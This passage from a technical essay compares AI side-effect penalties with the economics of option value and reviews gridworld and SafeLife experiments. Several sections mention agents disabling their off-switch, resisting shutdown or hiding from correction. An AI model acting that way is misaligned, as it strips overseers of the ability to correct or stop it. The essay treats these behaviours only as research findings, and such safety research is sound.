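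Lindner and colleagues are not convinced by the proposal to reward the agent for staying in a task's end state, and they consider offsetting unsolved. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of staying in that state. Some tasks have no definite end state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. Krakovna, asked on AXRP about a system that invents a cure for cancer, agreed that it would be hard to specify every good consequence that the agent should leave in place.

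Other researchers still use the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for an agent that is penalized only for negative effects on its surroundings.

### Rewarding the ability to do a later task

The 2020 paper also argues that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. For example, someone may want to put flowers in a vase that the agent has broken. If it were certain that neither the agent nor anyone else would have further use for the room, the breakage would not matter.

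Krakovna and colleagues turn this into an extra reward. The agent imagines that its current task ends and that a new one begins from the state it has reached. The new task is to get to a goal state chosen at random. The extra reward in state s is

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach its goal. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then, as if the task had a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. The weight β does the job of λ. The older approach of rewarding an agent for being able to return to its starting state is the special case with only one possible future task.

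In this basic form, the method leads the agent to interfere, since a future task might involve the sushi. The paper defines the problem formally by removing the task reward, so that the agent can collect only the extra reward. The agent has an incentive to interfere if the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, is then not the best policy.

A two-state example in the appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows how easily this happens. By default the world moves from state 0 to state 1 and can't return, but the agent can hold it in state 0. The agent gains by doing so whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), which is always the case when all future tasks are equally likely. With γ = 0.9, the agent will let the change happen only if a future task that needs state 1 is at least ten times as likely as one that needs state 0.

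The remedy is to add a hypothetical reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start, and to give both agents the same future task. The real agent collects the reward only when both have completed the task. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The reference agent has let the person eat the sushi and can never complete a task that involves it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

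Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. Random environments are harder. Suppose a person enters the room and knocks over the vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it would need to know which case it was in, which it cannot learn from an average over the two. In a simulation the designer can fix the random numbers, but nobody has a good equivalent for the real world.

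### How the future-task reward compares with relative reachability

In deterministic environments the filtered reward is relative reachability in another form. The larger number of steps gives the smaller reachability, so for each goal z the agent's future-task value is

min( R(s; z), R(s′; z) ) = R(s′; z) − max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

Averaging over all goals gives the average reachability from the baseline minus the relative-reachability penalty. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the agent can't change the first term, so of the two terms, only the penalty affects its choices.

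With the stepwise baseline, however, the agent's earlier actions help determine later baselines, so it can raise its reward by keeping options open in those baselines. In the sushi environment, it would gain by taking the dish off the belt early, so that later baselines still included the sushi. The future-task reward therefore needs a baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

The two methods also differ in whether the total penalty depends on how long the task takes. Suppose the agent destroys some options at the first step, for a relative-reachability loss of d, and finishes its task T steps later. Under the future-task method, it loses β(1 − γ)d at each step of the task and βd at the end. The discounted total is exactly βd, whatever the value of T. Under the original relative-reachability penalty, the agent loses λd at every step until the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the discounted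 total is about 18λd over 20 steps. The original penalty therefore encourages the agent to finish quickly as well as to preserve options.

### The penalties in the development example

The development example, with its later payoff of 10 or −12, is simple enough that we can calculate all of these by hand. Nothing changes unless the agent acts, so all three baselines are the preserved site.

For attainable utility, the two possible second-period payoffs can serve as the auxiliary reward functions. Under the good one, the agent can get 10 whether it develops now or later, so developing now produces a change of 0. Under the bad one, the most it can get is −12 if it has developed and 0 if it has not, a change of 12. The average change is 6.

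The relative reachability calculation uses two states, developed and preserved. Without discounting, both have a reachability of 1 from the preserved site. From the developed site, the agent can reach only the developed state. Development therefore lowers the preserved state's reachability from 1 to 0, so the average fall across the two states is 0.5. The filtered future-task reward gives the same loss, 0.5β.

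| Penalty for developing now | Original example | Bad payoff is −1,000 | Restoring the site costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability (undiscounted) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability (undiscounted) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attainable utility (average) | 6 | 500 | 3 |

Neither reachability measure includes the payoffs, so a site that might be slightly disappointing carries the same penalty as one that might be a catastrophe. The measures also omit the cost of restoration, a limitation that Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge. Both are zero if the agent can restore the site, however much that costs. Attainable utility responds to changes in the payoffs and the restoration cost, but only because the designer put the payoffs into the auxiliary reward functions.

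AUP's own formula adds the changes together, which makes PENALTY 12 instead of 6. The version of SCALE given above assumes that auxiliary rewards are positive, and some here are not. Adding 13 to every second-period payoff would make them all positive without changing which choice is best. PENALTY would still be 12 and SCALE would be 23 + 13 = 36, for a scaled penalty of one third. But adding 100 would work equally well, and the scaled penalty would then be about 0.06. Turner and colleagues show that the scaled penalty no longer depends on the added constant if the designer scales by the penalty for some mild action instead.

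Lindner and colleagues note that λ generally has to both convert the penalty into the units of the task reward and set how cautious the agent should be. In the development example, an agent that goes by expected payoffs assigns a value of 1 to developing and 0 to preserving. It will preserve the site if λ is above 2 with relative reachability, or above one sixth with the average form of attainable utility.

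## Do the penalties prevent irreversible harm in experiments?

The penalties mostly prevent irreversible harm in small simulated worlds, if the designer has chosen a suitable measure, baseline and penalty coefficient. Many of the tests use gridworlds, which are simple grids where the agent moves one square at a time. Researchers can define harm exactly in a gridworld. They train the agent on only the task reward and the penalty, then grade it on a separate, hidden score that also counts the harm it did.

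The main results on penalties are early ones, published between 2018 and 2022.

### Comparing measures and baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested every pairing of three measures (unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility) and three baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) in the box, sushi and vase environments. Each agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes (complete runs of the task). They averaged the results over 20 repetitions and scaled the hidden score so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant the bad behaviour being tested for.

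In the box environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0 because it pushed the box into the corner. Across all three baselines, agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1, while agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0.

Of the three environments, only the box provides real evidence that a penalty prevents irreversible damage. In the sushi and vase environments, the agent with no penalty already scored 0.8 and 0.98 and did very little harm, so these tests mainly show whether a penalty introduces harm. Some penalties did. With a starting-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt and scored 0. With an inaction baseline, agents with either of the discounted reachability measures put the rescued vase back on the belt and also scored 0. The stepwise baseline caused neither problem.

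Krakovna and colleagues also used the hidden score to choose the penalty coefficient. For each penalty in each environment, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best. The designer of a real robot can't do this, because the hidden score contains the preferences that the designer failed to write down. The good results therefore show what a penalty can achieve with a well-chosen coefficient, and a designer who has to guess may do worse. The failure of the unreachability penalty in the box environment is more conclusive, since none of the eight values helped.

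### Five tests with random goals

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in five gridworlds. "Options" is the box environment again, and "Offset" is a version of the vase on the belt. In "Damage", the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth across its route. In "Interference", the agent should let a moving pallet reach a person. In "Correction", the agent should not disable its off-switch, even though it will then be switched off before it reaches its goal.

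The agent earned 1 for completing the task and lost 2 on the hidden score if it caused the side effect. The researchers gave it 30 auxiliary reward functions, each assigning every state a random number between 0 and 1. They set λ to 0.67.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
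| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The full AUP agent used the stepwise baseline, counted both gains and losses, and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. The relative-reachability agent used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The table is therefore better evidence about the effects of those two choices than about whether reachability or attainable utility is the better measure.

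The AUP agent without a model learned only from experience and could not predict the later effects of its actions, so its penalty for disabling the off-switch was too small. No value of λ made it both reach the goal and leave the off-switch alone, because it left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and no agent reaches the goal with λ that high.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran the off-switch test, with partly different results. They too found that agents with an inaction baseline and a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. But all their agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, whereas Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. One possible reason is that Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty's coefficient, while Turner and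 colleagues kept theirs, λ, at 0.67.

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary reward functions and found that five were enough to protect the box. If the ability to pursue one random goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, the designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that protected the box. The result suggests that these abilities tend to rise and fall together, which supports the claim that an agent can protect the right goal by protecting arbitrary ones, at least in a room with a few dozen possible states.

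### A larger world

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* moved the test to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. SafeLife has billions of possible states. The agent earns reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells have no effect on the reward, and many green patterns are fragile. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

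The neural network behind the single auxiliary reward function was trained on 100,000 steps of random movement. The researchers compared the AUP agent with one that used the same standard learning algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects as a share of the plain agent's | Reward compared with the plain agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
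| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks, but by very different amounts. The figures also depend on which levels the game generates. In a separate set of runs on the first task in the table, the AUP agent with default settings had just over half the side effects of the plain agent, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment.

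The researchers also tried a cruder method, penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. On the two tasks where AUP helped least, this agent caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing, because a starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause.

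As in the gridworlds, the agent became useless when the coefficient λ was too large. The researchers raised λ gradually during training, to a final value of 0.1. With a final value of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving.

Two findings remain puzzling. AUP did well with a single auxiliary reward function and poorly with four or eight, although in the gridworlds adding functions had reduced side effects. And on two tasks the AUP agent earned more reward than the plain one, even though its penalty had nothing to do with the task. The researchers suspect the penalty may have helped the agent learn. If so, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from keeping options open.

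### Learning which actions an agent can undo

An agent may also be able to learn from experience which changes are permanent. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to predict which of two moments from the same run, shown in random order, came first. Whole vases always come before broken ones, so the network learns to predict that order with high confidence, which is a sign that the change is irreversible. If an agent often walks back and forth between two squares, the network can predict which position came first no better than chance.

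This method can label a move irreversible simply because the agent never happens to reverse it. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the network may classify the move to the bedroom as irreversible, even if the agent could go back. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and includes some randomness.

They used the estimates both to penalise changes that seemed hard to reverse and to veto such actions, making the agent choose again. They tested both methods in an environment called Turf, where an agent can reach its goal by crossing grass, which it ruins by stepping on it, or by following a stone path. The plain agent did not learn to avoid the grass, while the penalised agent learned to follow the path. With the veto, the agent never stepped on the grass, even during training, but it learned the task more slowly.

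The veto has a threshold, which works much like λ. If the threshold is too low, the agent ruins some grass, and if it is too high, the agent rejects every route to the goal. The perfect record also excludes the earlier runs from which the network learned, in which an agent moved at random and presumably ruined a good deal of grass.

Grinsztajn and colleagues also tested the penalty on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. With the penalty, the agent learned better and eventually solved all the levels consistently. But a stuck box usually makes the level unsolvable, so this experiment measured how well the agent learned its task, not whether it protected anything else.

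In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) estimated reversibility more directly, by recording how often the agent returns to a state within a few steps of leaving it. They combined a penalty based on this estimate with a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state after a move turns out much worse than expected. They tested the combination in two standard environments, with 100,000 episodes for each agent. In CliffWalking, the agent has to get past a cliff without stepping off. In Taxi, it picks up and drops off a passenger, and loses points for trying to do either in the wrong place.

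| Average per episode | Plain agent | Penalty only | Rollback only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in CliffWalking | 2.209 | 2.378 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Illegal actions in Taxi | 110.2 | 111.8 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The whole improvement came from the rollback. The penalty alone made the agent slightly worse than one with no protection, and adding the penalty to the rollback slightly reduced the reward in both environments.

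These results have little bearing on permanent damage. An agent that falls off the cliff loses 100 points and goes back to the start, so its mistake is serious but reversible, and the reward function already includes the loss. The rollback also requires some way to restore the previous state, which Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge is realistic in a simulated grid but can be difficult in a real system. Where restoration costs nothing, the economic model gives no premium for waiting.

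### Scoring agents after a correction

Most of these experiments count damage or task reward. An economist would also want to know whether the preserved options turn out to be useful once somebody learns more. Turner and colleagues tested this in 2022, using the Options and Damage gridworlds. The agent spent 10 steps following the policy it had learned, with or without the AUP penalty. It then received the true reward function and pursued that as well as it could. Its score was

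R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γ⁹R(s₉) + γ¹⁰V(s₁₀)

where R is the true reward function and V(s₁₀) is the most reward the agent could collect under it from the state it had reached by step 10. Neither agent had any information about R during training.

The researchers drew 1,000 true reward functions at random and subtracted the plain agent's score from the AUP agent's score on each.

| | Options | Damage |
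|---|---|---|
| AUP agent scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
| Mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |

The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.996, so the highest possible score is 250. The average gain is about 6% of the maximum in Options and about 0.5% in Damage. In Damage, the AUP agent did no better than the plain one on a typical reward function, and the positive mean comes from large gains on a minority of functions. Turner and colleagues write that they are unsure why the two environments differ.

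Even the result in Options may overstate how well the penalty would work for a real designer, whose goals are not random. The researchers drew the 20 auxiliary reward functions from the same random distribution as the 1,000 true ones, so the agent was protecting its ability to pursue the same kind of goal they graded it on.

The researchers also used a more realistic reward function, which gave 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The AUP agent finished ahead by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. This is unsurprising, since they had designed AUP to pass these tests. They then reversed the signs, so the agent should now cause the side effect and avoid the goal. The AUP agent fell behind by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage, because it could still do the damage after the correction.

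### Did any study vary what the agent would learn?

In the 2022 test, the correction always came at step 10. None of the other experiments gave the agent a new reward function partway through. So no study in this group varied when the agent would learn its true objective or how likely it was to learn it.

In the development example, suppose that the agent's penalty is large enough to make it preserve the site. Developing is worth 1 whether or not the agent learns the outcome before the second period. Preserving is worth 5 if it learns the outcome by then and 0 if it learns nothing, so the penalty raises the payoff by 4 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second.

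A researcher who counts developed sites would give the agent a perfect score in both cases. A researcher who always reveals the outcome, as in the 2022 test, would see only the gain of 4. Finding the loss requires running the case in which no news arrives.

One could test whether a penalty values information correctly by varying the chance of a correction and checking whether the agent gives up more of the task to preserve its options when a correction is likely. An AUP agent with a fixed λ would fail this test because its penalty does not depend on that chance. In the 2022 paper's theory, the right balance depends on the probability that the agent learns the true reward function at each step, but λ was fixed at 0.01 throughout the experiment.

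## Do the penalties measure the value of information or charge a fixed premium?

The penalties measure something closely related to the value of information, but they apply a fixed rate to its loss, even if nobody will ever learn anything.

The closest formal link between the two fields is a 2022 model by Turner and colleagues in which an agent finds out its true task only after starting work. They compare the model's solution with side-effect penalties but do not mention quasi-option value, so the economic reading of their results is inferred from the mathematics.

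### An agent that learns its task late

The model is called a *delayed-specification assistance game*. Its two players are a human, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, which knows only the candidate reward functions and their probabilities. At a random time, the human reveals the true reward function in full. The assistant can't learn anything about it before then or affect when the human reveals it.

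Once the assistant learns the true reward function, it should follow the best policy for it. Deciding how to act before then is harder.

Suppose the news comes at step t. Until then, the reward the assistant can expect in each state s is R̄(s), where R̄ is the expected reward function. From step t onwards it can collect the attainable utility of whatever state it has reached. It doesn't know in advance which reward function will apply, so it has to go by the *average attainable utility*

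A(s) = E[ V(s; R) ]

where V(s; R) is the most reward it could collect from s if R were the true reward function, and E averages over the candidates. Its total expected reward is

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗA(sₜ)

averaged over the times at which the news might come. The assistant should therefore give up some expected reward now if doing so puts it in a sufficiently better position when the news arrives.

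The game and the economists' two-period model share the assumption that the news comes from outside and the decision-maker can't get it sooner by acting. The two models also match when there is no learning. Turner and colleagues note that as the expected time of the news approaches infinity, the assistant can do no better than maximise R̄.

### The theorem for a constant arrival rate

The best policy is simplest if the chance of news arriving, called the arrival rate p, is the same at every step until it comes. Turner and colleagues argue that designers who know only the average time until a correction should assume a constant rate, because it assumes the least beyond that average. If a correction takes 10 steps on average, p is 0.1.

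They prove that, before the news, the assistant acts optimally if it maximises the reward function

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · A(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ in place of γ.

A short derivation shows where each term comes from. Let W(s) be the total reward that the assistant can expect from state s if it has not yet heard the news. It collects R̄(s) and moves to a new state s′. With probability p the news comes there, and the rest is worth A(s′). Otherwise the assistant is still in the dark and the rest is worth W(s′). So

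W(s) = R̄(s) + γ · max E[ p·A(s′) + (1 − p)·W(s′) ]

where the maximum is over the available actions. Write U(s′) for the expression in square brackets, which is the value of arriving in s′ before knowing whether the news will come there. Substituting the equation for W into the definition of U gives

U(s) = (1 − p)·R̄(s) + p·A(s) + (1 − p)γ · max E[ U(s′) ]

This is the standard equation for an agent with reward function R′ and discount factor (1 − p)γ.

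The first term of R′ is the expected reward in s, weighted by the chance that the assistant is still uninformed when it gets there. The second is the value of being in s when the news comes, weighted by the chance that it comes at that moment. The discount factor is smaller than γ because A(s) already includes everything that happens after the news, so the assistant should count later steps separately only to the extent that it may still be uninformed when it reaches them.

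The theorem also makes the problem much easier to solve, because planning with hidden information is intractable in general, while an ordinary Markov decision process can be solved efficiently. But the assistant still has to compute A(s), which means finding the best policy for each candidate reward function.

Turner and colleagues then rewrite the objective so that it looks like a penalty:

R̄(s) − [p / (1 − p)] · [ A(s∅) − A(s) ]

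Here s∅ is the state the world would be in if the assistant had done nothing since the start. If s∅ is uncertain, A(s∅) is an average over the possibilities. The discount factor is again (1 − p)γ. The penalty coefficient is the odds that the news arrives at a given step. The baseline only shifts the total by an amount the assistant can't affect.

### Splitting average attainable utility in two

A fall in average attainable utility is not always a loss of information value. An action can also lower A(s) simply by doing damage that the agent already expects. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, gives a definition that separates the two. He defines the value of reward information in a state as

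I(s) = A(s) − M(s)

where M(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from s under the expected reward function alone, V(s; R̄). An agent that will never hear any news can expect M(s). An agent that is about to hear all of it can expect A(s).

Turner proves that I(s) is never negative, because the best single policy for the average reward function can't do better, on average, than policies chosen separately for each candidate reward function. The economists' formulas for the informed planner and the blind planner differ in the same way.

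In the development example, just before the second choice, a preserved site has an average attainable utility of 5 (the informed planner's figure) and a value of 0 under the expected reward function (the blind planner's figure). Its value of reward information is the difference, 5. For a developed site, both figures are −1 and the value of reward information is 0, because no choice remains.

Developing therefore lowers average attainable utility by 6, which is the penalty the average form of attainable utility gave for this example. Of this, 1 is the later loss the agent would expect even without news. The other 5 is lost value of information, and only this part corresponds to quasi-option value.

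The same calculation works for the two variants of the example:

| Fall caused by developing | Average attainable utility | Value under the expected reward function | Value of reward information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Bad payoff is −1,000 | 500 | 495 | 5 |
| Restoring the site costs 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The last figure in each row equals the premium on preserving in the economic model. When the bad payoff is −1,000, the premium makes up only 1% of the fall in average attainable utility.

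Turner leaves open when the value of reward information is small. For the two-period case, economic results answer this question by showing when quasi-option value is small or zero.

### Counting the expected loss only once

Suppose the agent in the development example has probability p of learning the outcome before its second choice. Developing earns it 2 now but reduces its expected later payoff by 1 + 5p. The agent has an expected loss of 1 even if it doesn't learn the outcome, and an additional expected loss of 5 if it does, so the 5 is multiplied by p.

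This pattern holds throughout the delayed-specification game. Let C(s, a) be the amount that action a gives up under the expected reward function, compared with the best action for an agent that will never learn anything. Substituting A(s) = M(s) + I(s) into the equation for W shows that the assistant's best policy is the one that maximises the total of

pγ · I(s′) − C(s, a)

over the steps before the news, discounted by (1 − p)γ. The assistant should depart from the best no-news policy only if it gains enough value of information by doing so. In the development example, where later payoffs need no discounting, developing scores 0 and preserving scores 5p − 1.

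In this form, M(s) is no longer something to preserve for its own sake, because C already accounts for expected losses. This rearrangement, which is inferred from the theorem, gives the economists' rule for many periods, which is to add only the value of learning to the ordinary expected value of each action.

An attainable-utility penalty can break this rule by counting expected losses twice. An agent that judges actions by their expected payoffs values developing at 1, which already includes the later loss of 1. The penalty of 6 then includes that loss again.

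The error is small in the original example but can be large in others. Suppose developing yields 510 now, followed by either 10 or −1,000 with equal probability. Developing is then worth 15, while preserving is worth 5 if the agent is certain to learn the outcome first, so the agent should develop. But the average fall in attainable utility is 500, so it will develop only if λ is below 0.03. In the original example, the agent preserves the site only if λ is above one sixth. No single λ gives the right choice in both cases, although quasi-option value is 5 in each.

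The agent would choose correctly in both cases if it counted only the immediate payoff and λ were 1. It would develop in the first case, because 510 exceeds the penalty of 500, and preserve in the second, because 2 is less than the penalty of 6. When news is certain at the next step, the discount factor (1 − p)γ is zero, so the derived objective also leaves out later task rewards, but the usual penalties do not include this adjustment.

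### How the penalties in use differ from the derived objective

Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing penalty as a solution to their game. They describe the resemblance as one of form and encourage others to find conditions under which attainable utility preservation (AUP) would be optimal.

| | Derived objective | AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes counted | Gains offset losses | Gains and losses both penalised | Losses only |
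| Goals considered | Candidates, weighted by the agent's beliefs | Usually random reward functions | Every state, with equal weight |
| Rescaling | None | Divides by the current ability to pursue the goals | None |
| Price of a loss | Depends on p | Fixed λ | Fixed λ |

Whether gains offset losses makes no difference in the development example, because developing does not improve the agent's prospects under either reward function. The choice matters when an action trades one option for another. Suppose a robot moves the only ladder in a building from the east wing to the west wing. This raises its attainable utility by 4 if its true task is in the west wing and lowers it by 4 if the task is in the east wing, and the two are equally likely. The derived objective gives no penalty. A penalty that counts only losses averages 2, and one that counts absolute changes averages 4.

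The disagreement is greater when an action opens up new options. For example, the derived objective rewards the robot for picking up a key that would help with either task, relative reachability neither rewards nor penalises it, and AUP penalises it.

AUP penalises such gains partly so that an agent does not benefit from avoiding shutdown, for example by hiding in the factory, as Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019. The game omits this danger, because the human's message arrives whatever the assistant does. The 2022 paper also warns that an agent that maximises its own future ability may prevent people from correcting it or move out of their reach. In these cases the derived objective is wrong, because it holds the arrival rate fixed when the rate should fall if the agent hides.

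Turner and colleagues also tested a penalty without the absolute value in the same two gridworlds, with the same λ of 0.01. The agent learned the same policies as the AUP agent, so it got the same scores.

This is weaker evidence for the derived objective than it may appear. The formula printed for the test subtracts the agent's *gain* in attainable utility from its reward, so it penalises gains and rewards losses, the opposite of the derived objective. An agent using that formula should slightly favour pushing the box into the corner, so it is surprising that the tested agent behaved like the AUP agent. The sign may be a misprint. If it isn't, the experiment did not test the signed objective derived from the theory.

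### What random goals measure

The theory requires the candidate reward functions to represent what the agent believes about its task. AUP's auxiliary reward functions usually don't represent anyone's beliefs, because the designer draws them at random. This randomness is useful because it removes the part of the fall in average attainable utility that does not correspond to quasi-option value. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected reward is one half in every state, so M(s) is the same everywhere as long as nothing ends the episode. Any change in average attainable utility must then be a change in I(s), the value of reward information.

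The development example can be reworked with random goals by giving the developed and preserved states each their own random reward. An agent with a preserved site can choose whichever state turns out better and averages two thirds, while an agent with a developed site can only receive the developed state's reward, which averages one half. The difference of one sixth is entirely value of information.

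But this figure is the value of information to an imaginary designer who thinks every state is equally likely to be good. It stays at one sixth even if the bad payoff is −1,000, or if both outcomes are profitable and the real designer has nothing to learn. Random goals are a reasonable substitute for real beliefs if the things people might want to change their minds about also affect many goals at once, but a poor one if one rare possibility matters far more than the rest.

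Relative reachability involves a similar imaginary designer. Turner and colleagues note that their theorem approximately includes the future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues as a special case, in which the true task is to be in one particular state and every state is equally likely to be the target. The relative-reachability loss of 0.5 in the development example is therefore also entirely value of information.

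Weighting all states equally is a problem when some differences between states matter more than others. For example, if states differ only in whether a valley is wild and whether a certain pebble is whole, damming the valley and crushing the pebble carry the same penalty.

### Rescaling and timing

In the 2019 version of AUP, the agent divides the penalty by its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. An action that reduces this total by 1 incurs a scaled penalty of 0.01λ when the total is 100, and 0.1λ when the total is 10. The derived objective penalizes this loss equally in both cases. Rescaling makes little difference if the total stays fairly steady during a task, but if the total falls sharply, the agent becomes more cautious as it runs out of options, for reasons unrelated to what it might learn. The 2022 paper instead divides by the number of auxiliary reward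 functions, which brings the formula closer to the theory.

A constant λ fits the theory only if the arrival rate is also constant. Suppose the designers have scheduled a single review at step 10. The agent needs its options at that step, so losing one at step 3 does no harm if the agent can recover it by step 8. A penalty that applies equally at every step discourages even this temporary loss. The difference doesn't matter for permanent damage, since an option the agent destroys at step 3 will still be missing at step 10. Turner and colleagues corrected every agent at step 10 in their experiment, so the theorem for a constant arrival rate did not apply to it.

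The derived objective also assumes that the news removes all doubt. Real corrections usually leave some, which reduces their value. Suppose a survey of the site in the development example will move the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 70% or 30%. After a favourable survey, developing has an expected payoff of 3.4, and after an unfavourable one the agent will leave the site wild. Waiting for the survey is therefore worth 1.7, compared with 5 for waiting for certainty. An agent that uses A(s) would act as if waiting for the survey were worth 5.

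### If nobody will learn anything

Economists would test the penalties by removing the prospect of learning. In the development example, quasi-option value then falls from 5 to 0, but the attainable-utility penalty stays at 6λ and the relative-reachability penalty stays at 0.5λ.

By this test, the penalties in use charge a flexibility premium. Their measure of lost options behaves like the value of information in some ways. It falls to zero when the agent can undo its action without loss and, with suitable goals, when new information could not change the later choice. But λ is a fixed weight that does not depend on whether the agent will ever be able to use the options it has kept.

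The derived objective passes the test because the weight on lost attainable utility approaches zero as p does, which leaves the agent with the expected reward function.

A positive charge can be defended even when no news is coming, because the theorem assumes that R̄ is a correct average over everything the designer might want, and a real task reward may not be. Suppose a robot could save time worth 2 by breaking a vase, and there is a 3 in 10 chance that the owner values the vase at 10. The expected harm is 3, so the robot should walk round the vase even if it will never learn what the owner thinks. If the designer forgot about vases, the task reward includes none of this harm, and a penalty above 2 leads to the right choice.

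In that case the penalty stands in for an expected cost, which an economist would include in the ordinary comparison before considering option value. Random auxiliary goals give a poor estimate of that cost, because a broken vase is on average worth as much under them as a whole one. The penalty protects the vase only because the damage is hard to undo, so it works to the extent that people tend to value things that are hard to replace.

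### The case for a generic charge

The best argument for a fixed premium is that nobody can reliably supply the beliefs that the correct calculation needs. Turner and colleagues concede that the probabilities of the candidate reward functions are hard to specify in practice. They think existing penalties produce behaviour that is "reasonably insensitive" to those probabilities, but they do not prove this and say it needs further theoretical work.

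Mistaken beliefs can badly distort an estimate of quasi-option value. Suppose the true chance of the good outcome in the development example is 50%, but the designer is confident it is 95%. The calculated quasi-option value falls from 5 to 0.6, and the agent develops a site it should have preserved. If the designer omits the bad outcome, as usually happens with side effects, the calculated value is zero. An attainable-utility penalty that gives the two reward functions equal weight stays at 6 whatever the designer believes.

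The same insensitivity makes the agent do worse when the designer's confidence is justified. If the chance of the good outcome really is 95%, developing now is worth 10.9 and waiting to learn the outcome is worth 9.5. An agent with a λ above one third will wait anyway and lose 1.4 on average. Whether protection against overconfidence is worth this loss depends on how often designers are overconfident and how much worse the unforeseen outcomes are than the foreseen ones. Neither can be estimated from the gridworld experiments, because the researchers chose both the tasks and the damage.

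The argument gives designers a reason to use generic goals instead of their own list, but it doesn't justify setting λ without considering whether anyone will review the agent's work. A designer who can't say what the true reward function is may still know whether that review will happen. For example, someone who launches a probe that nobody can contact again knows that no correction will reach it.

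## How should expected learning and discounting set the strength of the penalty?

If people may still correct an agent, the right penalty for losing options depends on how soon the correction is likely to come and how heavily the agent discounts the future. A permanent loss starts to matter when somebody would have used the lost option, so its weight is the expected discount factor at that time, a number between 0 and 1.

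### Why the coefficient and the discount factor change together

In the 2022 model of Turner and colleagues, the agent has probability p of learning its true reward function at each step. Until it does, it should use a penalty coefficient of p/(1 − p) and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ.

Suppose an action permanently lowers average attainable utility by L. The agent pays the penalty at every later step, for a discounted total of

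[p/(1 − p)] · L · [ (1 − p)γ + (1 − p)²γ² + … ] = L · pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

The 1 − p in the coefficient's denominator cancels one power of 1 − p in the discount factor. The result is a sum over all steps of the probability that the news comes at that step, multiplied by the discount for that step. Turner and colleagues do not give this sum, but it follows from their formula.

A designer who copied the coefficient without changing the discount factor would make the agent far too cautious. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the correct total is 0.91L. Leaving the discount factor at 0.99 gives a total of 11L, which in effect counts the loss of the same option eleven times.

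As p approaches 0, the penalty disappears and the discount factor rises to γ. As p approaches 1, the coefficient grows without limit, but the agent's caution does not, because the discount factor approaches 0 at the same time and the total weight on a permanent loss never exceeds γ. The agent's choice then depends almost entirely on the average attainable utility of its next state, because it will almost certainly learn its task there.

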